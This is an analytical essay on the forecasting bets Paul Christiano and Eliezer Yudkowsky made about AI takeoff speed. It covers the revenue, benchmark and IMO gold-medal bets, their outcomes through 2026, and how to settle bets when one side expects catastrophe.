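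Christiano didn't want that bet, because stagnation would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky. Only a big jump in value would count against him. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano could win if income grew along a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky could win if it looked "jumpier", but Yudkowsky didn't know how to measure jumpiness.

It is hard but possible to write a bet that distinguishes gradual growth from a sudden jump. Suppose income runs $10, $20, $40 and $80 million over four years in one case, and $10, $11, $12 and $80 million in another. Both paths contain three doublings, so a bet on the final figure can't distinguish them. Christiano suggested a rule that can in a later comment about machine translation. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that most of the growth, counted in doublings, would fall in years when the value less than tripled. The first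 path meets that condition because income only doubles each year, but the second fails it because 91% of the growth comes in the last year, when income rises almost sevenfold.

Both men also saw ways the bet could be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers might take years to adopt a tool that had improved overnight, so its income would rise gradually. Competition might also hold prices down, so that sellers earned little from an enormously useful tool.

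Christiano's forecast for coding-tool revenue was almost certainly far too low. He had it doubling every year from $10 million in 2021, which gives $320 million in 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Coding tools would need to supply only about a third of 1% of that to beat the forecast. But this doesn't settle whether revenue grew smoothly or in jumps, which is the question the two men cared about. Revenue that steadily multiplied by 2.5 every year would have reached about $1 billion, three times Christiano's figure.

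They also discussed Nvidia, whose chips Christiano said sold at a tenfold markup. Yudkowsky thought such a lead sounded unlike the world Christiano described, in which competitors stay close together. Christiano replied that the lead had been worth little while Nvidia sold few chips, and that rivals such as Google would erode it. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was happy to use TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, as the comparison. He had made a similar bet with his own money over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%.

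Yudkowsky had no competing prediction. He said people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but he thought comparing two stocks would be noisy, and TSMC's price also depended on whether China invaded Taiwan. So Christiano would have been betting against the stock market, and over three years he would have lost badly. The two companies were worth roughly the same in September 2021, and in June 2024 Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. That counts against Christiano's forecast of how fast competitors catch up, but Yudkowsky can't take credit for the result because he didn't predict it.

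By the end of the evening Christiano thought he understood why they kept failing to agree on bets about money. He had assumed that anyone who expected an AI to end the world out of nowhere should also expect AI products to start earning $100 billion a year out of nowhere. Yudkowsky didn't expect that revenue, because he thought regulation and general sluggishness would block the products. That removed most of the disagreements they could easily have written down as bets.

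### Why near-term events told them so little

A likelihood ratio measures how far an event favours one view over another. It is the event's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other. If both probabilities are 90%, the ratio is 1, and seeing the event happen doesn't help anyone judge who is right.

Most near-term events had ratios close to 1 because both men forecast them by extrapolating current trends. On 21 September, when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky made their longest search for bets, Christiano said he would extrapolate trends everywhere. Yudkowsky answered that any superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) could do that, and that he could simply ask one. He later described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly.

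In an invented example, Anna expects a gradual takeoff and Ben expects an abrupt one.

| Event | Anna's probability | Ben's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows by 2–4% next year | 92% | 94% | 1.02, favouring Ben |
| A given benchmark doesn't break above its trend next year | 90% | 85% | 1.06, favouring Anna |
| AI companies' revenue at least doubles next year | 60% | 50% | 1.2, favouring Anna |
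| World output doubles over four years before anything more abrupt happens | 80% | 5% | 16, favouring Anna |

Anna and Ben disagree strongly about the last event but barely about next year. If the benchmarks were independent, 49 of them would all have to stay on trend to support Anna's view as strongly as the four-year doubling would. Even Anna expects about five of those 49 to break from their trends.

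Larger disagreements about unlikely events help settle the dispute, but slowly. In the comments under the September transcript, Christiano considered eight events, each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of them happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by 2 to 1. If exactly one did, it would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.5 to 1. So even with a threefold difference on every question, eight questions might only double the odds.

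Yudkowsky did offer one definite forecast. He expected AI to keep getting faster at going from just managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it, as he thought it had between chess and Go. Christiano was delighted and offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. But Yudkowsky expected that somebody would collect the data and find that the interval had been shrinking for years. Christiano would then extrapolate that trend, and Yudkowsky would have nothing left to disagree with.

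He thought they would reveal their differences better if neither could look at the graphs. They could be told the values for 2010 and 2011, say, and guess the rest. That would test each man's view of how the world works before he had adjusted it to fit the data. But both already knew much of the data.

They also considered having Christiano bet against superforecasters. He thought he could beat them on most questions about machine learning, and Yudkowsky agreed that such a record would earn Christiano credit even if it didn't show who was right about takeoff. These bets wouldn't have required the two to disagree, but they would have tested only Christiano's skill as a forecaster. Someone can be very good at predicting next year's benchmark scores and still be wrong about what happens when AI starts to improve itself.

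### A basket of benchmarks

Cotra thought a bet on many trends at once would suit Yudkowsky, because he believed that some trend would break upward but admitted he could not have said in 2015 that it would be Go. She first suggested MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and asked whether he would prefer six benchmarks to one. Later she proposed that he and Christiano choose a set of performance measures and bet on how many would, within two or three years, break above the trend that relates a model's size to its performance. The more that did, the more the result would favour Yudkowsky over Christiano. She offered to find somebody to do the legwork.

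Yudkowsky agreed that their disagreement would show up more clearly across a portfolio of trends than in any single one. But he worried about what Christiano would count as a "break", and he expected most benchmark trends to continue because researchers aim at the tests. His main fear was that they would both look up how often trends had broken in the past and arrive at the same number. Christiano was willing to bet as soon as somebody gave him a way to count breaks, but nobody did.

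The example of Anna and Ben shows why that number mattered. With 20 independent benchmarks, Anna expects two to break and Ben expects three. Two breaks would favour Anna by about 5 to 4, and three would favour Ben by about as much, so the basket would hardly be worth the trouble. If Ben instead gave each benchmark a 40% chance of breaking, two breaks out of 20 would favour Anna by about 90 to 1. Cotra's proposal could have been a very good test if Yudkowsky had expected far more breaks than Christiano did, but he never gave a figure.

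Nobody can score the basket now because its contents were never chosen. Several measures of AI progress have since accelerated, including the length of tasks that AI can complete, but those are trends over time. Cotra proposed a trend against model size, so that spending more on bigger models wouldn't count as a break in the trend. The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models, so an outsider could not draw most of the graphs.

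### An innovation worth more than four times the compute

The most promising candidate for a bet came from Christiano, who said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, any clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky thought he would be extremely likely to win that bet as stated, and asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models. Christiano looked up the original paper and found that transformers had matched earlier systems with about a hundredth of the computing power when translating English to German, and about a tenth when translating English to French. This surprised him, and he accepted it as evidence against his view.

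But Christiano didn't expect gains as large as the transformer's to continue. He thought that as more people work on a problem, each new idea should add less to what they have already found. He guessed that the largest gains in machine translation were already below tenfold, and that they would be below twofold for AI doing transformative work. Yudkowsky did expect more gains as large as the transformer's. This was a rare case where their views of how AI develops led them to disagree about the next few years, and both said so.

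They then had to decide which advances would count. Christiano wanted to compare a new method with the best methods of the same date, on a task that many people were already trying to improve. Finding the idea also had to take little work compared with the earlier work on the problem. He would be more surprised if a new method matched an old result with a tenth of the computing power than if it reached a result that the old method couldn't match with ten times the computing power. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the second case because he thought methods eventually stop improving, however much computing power they get. He also doubted that anyone would publish the figures for an expensive model.

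They did agree on one example: Christiano said it would count significantly against him if, in the following year, DeepMind beat Google Brain, another Google laboratory, at translation by a factor of ten in computing power. They left the general version for later.

The best candidate since then is probably the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which likely explains much of the gap in capability scores between GPT-4o and o3. To settle the bet, a judge would have to work out how much more computing power GPT-4o would have needed to reach o3's score without that training, and decide whether a method that a large laboratory spent heavily to develop is a "clever innovation" or ordinary progress. Yudkowsky could claim a win because the effect was large, but Christiano could reasonably object that the method took a lot of work to develop.

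Christiano and Yudkowsky were more successful at scoring an event after it happened. In November 2021, they argued about EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from two hours of play. Christiano later pointed out that the improvement seemed smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, and that DeepMind had published similar results immediately afterwards and seemed not to have cared much about that test. He thought he should get some credit every time an apparently shocking result turned out to be boring. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote "you win a Bayes point", meaning informal credit for the better prediction.

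### Signs that only Christiano could win on

Some events would have been strong evidence, but they were a long way off and could favour only one side. Yudkowsky thought that spending of more than $50 billion on a single AI project would slightly favour Christiano's view. At $10 trillion, he thought the likelihood ratio might be about 20 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had mentioned $100 billion as a possible cost of training one model at Google. After seeing Yudkowsky's figure, he estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. That total covers far more than one model, so he may not have expected spending on a single project to reach $10 trillion, the event on which Yudkowsky was offering to concede.

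The other sign was pay, and Cotra asked whether good hardware and software researchers would earn $20 million a year before the end. Yudkowsky later said that if ordinary, fairly good programmers earned that much, the world would have become much stranger than he expected, and he would concede a great victory to Christiano.

Neither has happened. Ten trillion dollars is about a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and no company has spent close to that on one model. Ordinary programmers don't earn $20 million either. A few star researchers with pay packages that large would not satisfy Yudkowsky's wording, though they might satisfy Cotra's.

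But Yudkowsky hasn't won anything, because Christiano never said that these things would happen by 2026. Even with a deadline, one outcome would have been much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose Christiano had given the $10 trillion model a 20% chance by some date and Yudkowsky 1%. The evidence would favour Christiano by 20 to 1 if the model appeared by then, but Yudkowsky by only about 1.2 to 1 if it didn't.

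Yudkowsky had noticed the imbalance and asked Christiano to name events that would make him worry that Yudkowsky was right. Christiano named several, including AI that was technically able to run factories that build factories but had very little economic effect. Another was AI that could completely replace human programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. He would also count slow growth of the AI industry as a whole as significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he expected the industry to reach absurd levels quite fast. Most of these were as hard to judge as anything else they had discussed. Industry growth is easier to judge, and it has been fast, as Christiano expected. This is only modest evidence for his view, because Yudkowsky's view also allowed for fast growth.

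### A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what should *not* happen before world output doubled in four years. Christiano answered that he ruled out only things that would themselves cause such a doubling. Yudkowsky found this too safe to be useful. He wanted an event that was consistent with Christiano's view but would still look more like the world Yudkowsky expected. His own candidate was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

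A machine proof of the hypothesis seemed like a suitable bet. Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to come only after broader economic change, since a proof earns very little money and needs no regulator's approval. He suspected that AI could become good at mathematics without being the kind that ends the world, which gave him a good chance of winning while there was still time for people to notice. He didn't insist on the bet for the same reason, since the hypothesis might be unusually easy for existing methods to attack even if they were still several big ideas short of general intelligence.

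Christiano thought there was a 1/3 chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%, which would have made this an excellent test. On those numbers, if the proof came first, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by about 2.7 to 1, and if the growth came first, it would favour Christiano by at least 6.7 to 1.

Yudkowsky corrected Christiano, saying he was confident that rapid growth wouldn't come before the end of the world but much less confident that the proof would, because the people building AI might never get round to it or might not announce it. He put the chance of a proof before the end at about 65% if the end was fairly far off, and 40% if it came within about five years. He also worried that the 7% threshold was too low, since growth might reach it in the long run without much help from AI, and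 he didn't know how anyone would judge whether AI had caused it. He asked whether Christiano would at least agree that a proof before big AI-driven growth sounded more like Yudkowsky's world than Christiano's.

When they resumed on 24 September, Christiano largely withdrew the idea. He said a proof would be "not that surprising". His naive guess put formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the range of useful things AI might do, and perhaps lower, because it resembled board games and an obvious approach already seemed to be working. He expected 7% growth to come relatively late, which left plenty of time for a proof first. He gave no new probability, and they moved on to discussing innovations worth more than four times the compute.

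The Riemann Hypothesis was proved before world growth reached Christiano's threshold. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, less than half of Christiano's threshold.

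Whether this is the event they discussed depends on how much human help the wording allows. Yudkowsky wrote of a "machine-proven" hypothesis and Christiano of an "automated proof". Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof still seems to count for their purpose, because both men were asking what AI would be able to do before the economy changed, and mathematicians without AI had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. But a strict judge could say that a proof guided by an expert isn't automated, so a written bet would have needed a sentence about human guidance, which neither man mentioned.

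If the proof counts, it is weak evidence for Yudkowsky. He gave 40–65% to a proof before the end of the world, so his probability for a proof before 7% growth can't have been higher. Compared with Christiano's 1/3, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by at most 1.2 to 1 on his lower figure and 2 to 1 on his higher one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely, and had no other evidence, should now give Yudkowsky's view at most 55% on the lower figure or 66% on the higher. Christiano's later remarks weaken the evidence further. If he would have said 50% on 24 September, the ratio runs from 1.25 to 1 in Christiano's favour on Yudkowsky's lower figure to 1.3 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour on his higher one.

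The result bears out Yudkowsky's suspicion that AI's mathematical ability could run far ahead of its effect on world growth. It is weaker evidence on whether powerful AI can arrive before AI makes much money, because the proof came from one of two companies that together were already earning about $100 billion a year. Christiano had expected that sort of income to come well before the end.

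## What did the Mathematical Olympiad bet test, and what did its result show?

The clearest disagreement from the 2021 talks was over whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42, and roughly the top tenth of contestants win gold. Christiano (2022) published his and Yudkowsky's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, and explained how he would change his mind if he lost. They staked their credit as forecasters, not money.

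### The forecasts

Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the contest's time limits. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that such an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky offered no number. Christiano thought bronze or silver was much more likely, perhaps 20%, and said neither result would change his views.

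Yudkowsky and Christiano took most of the conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. It also required developers to open-source the AI before the contest began. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make the forecast fail even if an AI could win gold, and Christiano left it out. The systems that reached gold in 2025 were unreleased company models, so they would not have met the requirement.

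Both men made their estimates quickly. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold below 4%, then doubled it within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky spent less time on his estimate, apparently doubling a Metaculus forecast. Christiano encouraged him to raise it before the contests started, since Christiano would then earn more if no AI won gold. In the end, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

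### What a win was worth

Yudkowsky and Christiano kept score in bits of epistemic credit. A forecaster earns one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability a rival gave it, and each bit doubles the weight the forecaster deserves relative to that rival. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits.

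Under this rule, an observer who initially trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight after a gold medal. After four years without one, the observer would give Christiano 52%. Christiano would need nearly eight such wins to offset one loss.

The rule is fair to Christiano because both men expected him to win, but one such bet can be expected to settle little. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, per bet. He would need about 20 similar bets to gain one bit. Christiano made the same point when he called these updates "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio.

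Christiano originally wrote that a gold medal should double the weight given to Yudkowsky. One reader thought this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote, adding that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. The bet compared forecasts that each man made with a few hours of thought, while the doubling rule assumes that each forecast is exactly what the man's view of AI implies.

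Suppose an observer thinks Christiano's view, worked out carefully, has a 60% chance of implying an 8% probability of a gold medal and a 40% chance of implying 16%, and that those chances are reversed for Yudkowsky's view. The probability of gold is then 11.2% under Christiano's view and 12.8% under Yudkowsky's, so a gold medal favours Yudkowsky's view by only 1.14 to 1, or about 0.2 bits.

Christiano's revision is a good reason for this caution. If he had stopped at 4%, Yudkowsky would have earned two bits instead of one from the same medal, with no difference in either man's view of AI. Yudkowsky's probability also wasn't especially high. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, which would have earned 0.9 bits more than Yudkowsky did, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, since he would have preferred Yudkowsky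 to hold the more contrarian position.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AI had solved four of that year's six problems, a silver-medal score, taking up to three days on some of them. *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a forum discussion of the announcement, includes an estimate that Yudkowsky could now expect to earn more than half a bit, because a prediction market put the chance of gold at 69%. But neither man earned anything from the silver itself.

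That market was on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money. Its title referred to the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's wording referred to an AI built before the contest. On the market's page, one trader argued that a new model should count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Shortly before the result, he wrote much fuller resolution criteria in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would give no partial credit and accept only one final proof for each problem. A company could not run a hundred attempts and report whichever won gold, or adjust its system after seeing the questions. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also said he would have given about 10% rather than 8% to a version in which AI could attempt the 2025 problems until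 the end of the year.

Later that July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems within the time limits. Both models scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Christiano confirmed the outcome, according to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and the market resolved to yes.

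### Which problem was the hardest?

Christiano's 4% forecast required a rule for identifying the hardest problem. He would have preferred to choose it after seeing the questions, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. His rule counted problem 6 as the hardest by default, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
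|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | Combinatorics | Number theory |
| Problem 6 | Algebra | Combinatorics |
| "Hardest" under the rule | Problem 3 | Problem 6 |
| Did the leading AI systems solve it? | No | No |

In 2024 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 3, one of the two that DeepMind's AI failed to solve. Most people would call problem 6 the hardest, because only five contestants fully solved it, and the AI solved that one. Someone who used this ordinary meaning of "hardest" and ignored the time limit would have said in 2024 that Christiano's 4% event had happened.

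Christiano wanted the exceptions because the bet was meant to use a problem that was hard for machines, and he expected mechanical methods to work on most geometry and some kinds of algebra. He was much more confident that AI would struggle with combinatorics problems that each need a new idea. Problem 6 in 2024 was a functional equation, in which the solver must work out what a function can be from a condition it satisfies. One trader on the Manifold page thought the AI had arguably been lucky that Problem 6 was of this type.

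The rule could also select a problem that was too easy for a machine. A commenter noticed that a computer with the right tool could prove problem 3 from 2005 in one line. That problem would have counted as the "hardest" if problem 6 had been geometry that year. Christiano replied that there might be a 10% chance of a similar problem landing in the hardest slot in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious attempt would solve it. Together these give 5%, already above his forecast of 4%. As an alternative, he suggested asking somebody who hadn't seen any machine results which problem looked hardest for a machine. That would have avoided such accidents, but the forecast would then have depended on one person's judgement.

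The 2025 result was clear, since problem 6 was the hardest in both senses and neither company's model solved it. Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem, but he earned no credit because Yudkowsky had given no probability for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have earned only log₂(96/92), about 0.06 bits.

AI solved all six problems a year later. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote was the first to score full marks. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up, but it would have failed a year later, because those models solved every problem the bet's rule could have picked.

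### Did the bet test takeoff or timelines?

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought he would learn little from it about whether trends can be extrapolated, because AI had almost no Olympiad record to extrapolate from. He also thought he would learn little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

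These statements are easier to reconcile if a hard takeoff is more likely when AI arrives early. Evidence that AI will come sooner is then indirect evidence for a hard takeoff, even if it isn't evidence about how progress works. Suppose Christiano gave a hard takeoff a 60% chance if transformative AI arrived by 2040 and 20% otherwise. With a 25% chance of arrival by 2040, his overall probability would be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, as he said. Raising the chance of arrival by 2040 to 40% would raise the probability of a hard takeoff to 36%.

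That is well short of 50%. Even if every takeoff before 2040 were hard, the same shift would raise the total only to 44%. Arrival dates could explain more of the increase if the medal also made the 2020s more likely than the 2030s. But Christiano also thought a gold medal would suggest that takeoff is limited by "sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than by gradual, smooth scaling. If a modest effort in a neglected field could win gold, other abilities might also be achievable and appear suddenly once somebody tried.

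Both statements can be true, because the second reason is about neglected fields and the disclaimer is about crowded ones. But the size of the update is harder to defend. Going from 30% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, which is more than one bit of evidence. Christiano expects the research that leads to transformative AI to be among the most crowded fields, and he said he learned little about such fields from the bet. A smaller update, closer to what arrival dates alone would justify, seems more consistent with the rest of what he wrote.

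The gold came from language models, which were by then among the most heavily funded technologies in the world. He had thought that any gold would probably come from a more traditional theorem prover, in a year when the threshold was low. However, Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that OpenAI's result began with a bet by a three-person team a few months before the contest. That fits his idea that a small, deliberate effort can bring an ability forward, though imperfectly, since the team was building on years of investment by its employer.

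*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that the gold medal followed a smooth trend. The post applies METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete to Olympiad problems, which take a contestant about an hour and a half each, and concludes that a gold medal for a language model was "not unlikely" by 2025. Commenters replied that a calculation made afterwards doesn't show that an event was predictable, and that a trend in software tasks may not apply to mathematics. These objections are fair, but if the post is right, Christiano lost the bet because progress was both smooth and fast, which is compatible with his view of takeoff.

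The main problem with the bet is that it couldn't separate takeoff speed from timelines, meaning how soon powerful AI arrives. Christiano expected AI to arrive fairly late as well as gradually, and Yudkowsky was readier to believe in early successes. A third forecaster who expected AI to arrive early and gradually might have given an AI gold medal a 30% chance and beaten them both. After the result, one commenter admitted losing track of what the disagreement was about, and recalled that people used to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano believed in both.

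Christiano's own reasoning about the Olympiad mostly concerned when transformative AI would arrive. In a 2023 comment that is evidently his, under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, he wrote that Olympiad problems were easier than real research but not very far from it. He would be surprised if getting from a gold medal to transformative research took more than 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, along with a similar effort to collect data for research tasks. If an AI had won gold in 2023, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030. This reasoning leaves open whether the last steps to transformative AI will be gradual.

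### How much did the medals reveal about AI?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little even about mathematical ability, because of that year's problems. It uses the US team coach's difficulty ratings, which give an easy problem 5 and the hardest ones 50. The models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one.

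AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think model solved one rated 30 from a US contest that spring, and DeepMind's 2024 system solved one rated 40. Epoch AI found that the five could mostly be solved by doing the obvious thing. Problem 1, the easiest for people, gave the models some trouble because it required spatial intuition, and they wrote paragraphs of algebra where a one-sentence argument would have been enough. On this account, the real achievement was reliability, because each model had one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

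Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned before the contest that a gold medal for DeepMind's specialized system might mean nothing if no problem required much creativity. Epoch AI's later scepticism therefore wasn't just an excuse for having been surprised.

But the medals can be uninformative by Epoch AI's standard and still matter a lot to the bet, because Epoch AI compared the models with those of a few months earlier, while Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021. One way to measure the surprise is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave the event. The surprise was 3.6 bits for someone who had given gold 8%, and 1.2 bits for a trader at the market's 45% just before the result. Most of what Christiano had to learn was therefore visible before July 2025, as AI improved at mathematics over the previous three years.

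A different mix of problems could easily have changed who won, though. In a year with two hard problems, a system that solved only the other four would score 28 points, which is often too few for gold. Yudkowsky would then have lost, even with almost the same AI. The perfect scores in 2026 suggest that bad luck would have delayed the gold medal by about a year, but by then the bet would have been over.

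In July 2025, just before the result, Christiano described his first, much lower numbers as a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field. The bet also involved a selection effect, because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he disagreed with most. Someone who offers to bet on almost anything should expect opponents to find his worst numbers, so losing such a bet is weaker evidence about the rest of his forecasts. Christiano suspected that his final figure was also too low because he had wanted to stay consistent.

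But he didn't think these biases were the main explanation. Public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That fits his 8% estimate quite well, since he had said that gold would take unusually fast progress or a lucky set of problems, and by the end of the month AI had had both.

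## How can a bet on takeoff be paid if one side expects catastrophe?

Both men could expect to live to see the deadline of the Olympiad bet, but that may not be true of a bet on takeoff itself. Someone who expects life to stay ordinary until everyone suddenly dies can lose such a bet while money is still useful, but if she wins, nobody will be left to pay her. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says the worlds the two men expect "look the same until you are dead".

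The problem also distorts the odds that people will accept. Suppose Clara gives a 70% chance to a sudden end with no economic boom first, 10% to a boom, and 20% to neither by some deadline. She is 90% confident that there won't be a boom, so she should be willing to risk $9 to win $1 by betting against it. But she can collect only if neither happens, which she gives a 20% chance, and she has to pay if there is a boom, which she gives 10%. The most she can sensibly risk to win $1 is therefore $2. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from that bet would conclude that she gave the boom a one-in-three chance.

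### Christiano's growth bet

In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky again listed events he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including enormous pay for ordinary programmers and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano responded to another item on the list, a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end, and said he was happy to bet on fast growth.

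He gave more than a 25% chance that real growth would exceed 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that the growth came from automation, not from something like recovery after a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%, so an economy that had shrunk by almost a third could meet the target just by returning to its old size. Yudkowsky had already doubted that anyone could judge whether AI had caused a spell of growth, and this condition left that judgement to the two bettors.

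Yudkowsky would win once the end seemed too close to leave time for four such years. One sign would be 50% growth in one year after less than 10% the year before. Another would be clear evidence that runaway AI research was about to begin.

These terms don't match Christiano's output-doubling definition very well. In the first of the two invented economies from earlier, growth starts at 3% and doubles every year. By the end of year 6 it has been above 10% for four years, and Christiano wins. In the second, growth is 3% in years 1 and 2 and then triples every year, to 9%, 27% and 81%. This path never triggers Yudkowsky's 50% rule. If the world lasted through year 7, growth would have been above 10% in years 4 to 7, and Christiano would win again, even though his definition counts this path as a fast takeoff.

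The terms also don't pay Yudkowsky in the world he mainly expected, where growth stays ordinary until a sudden catastrophe, leaving him no period of unusual growth in which to collect. He could still win if the world reached 2045 without the boom, but that would mostly mean AI had neither transformed the economy nor killed anyone.

Christiano called paying only just before the end, on rather arbitrary conditions, "kind of unsatisfying." Moving the deadline beyond 2045 would raise his probability of fast growth but make Yudkowsky wait longer. A threshold above 10% might be a better test, but it would lower the probability, and he thought they would learn more from disagreeing about more likely events. He also suggested softer milestones, such as training runs costing $1 billion, because worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified.

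A bet from August 2026 handles rebounds much better. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest level recorded at least a year before that quarter. If output per person falls from 100 to 80 and returns to 100 a year later, it has grown by 25%, but this doesn't count because it is no higher than the old peak. The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter.

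The stakes imply a 20% chance of explosive growth among futures in which the bet can be paid. If Clara's probabilities applied to 2033, she should take MacAskill's side even though she thinks a boom is only 10% likely, because a boom makes up a third of the futures in which she could settle a bet. The bet also doesn't distinguish a gradual takeoff from an abrupt one, since either could produce a year of 15% growth.

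### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects catastrophe can still benefit from money paid in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

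This bet is about extinction, not takeoff speed. Caplan wins if AI gradually doubles world output and nobody dies, or if AI makes little progress.

To find the break-even probability of survival, suppose the lender pays *L* now and receives *R* after *T* years if the world survives, which has probability *p*. Let *r* be the real interest rate at which someone would exchange money now for money later if there were no danger of catastrophe. The expected repayment is then worth *pR*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. The lender breaks even when this equals *L*, so *p* = *L*(1 + *r*)^*T*/*R*. For $100 lent, $200 repaid and a term of 13 years, the results are:

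| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 4% | 83% |
| 5.5% | 100% |

At a 2% interest rate, the bet is good for Caplan if he thinks the world has more than a 65% chance of surviving to 2030, and good for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance is lower.

The formula assumes that both bettors would otherwise spend the money fairly soon. If Caplan would have saved his $100 until 2030, a catastrophe would make his savings as worthless as his winnings. He then only has to compare the two in futures where the world survives, so *p* drops out of the formula. That explains why he described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

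Much the same is true for Yudkowsky if he can borrow elsewhere. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. A bank loan at a real rate of 3% would cost Yudkowsky less than Caplan's money, whatever the chance of doom. But someone paying 8% on other debts should accept Caplan's offer even if they are certain the world will survive, because $100 of that debt would grow to $272 by the time the bet came due.

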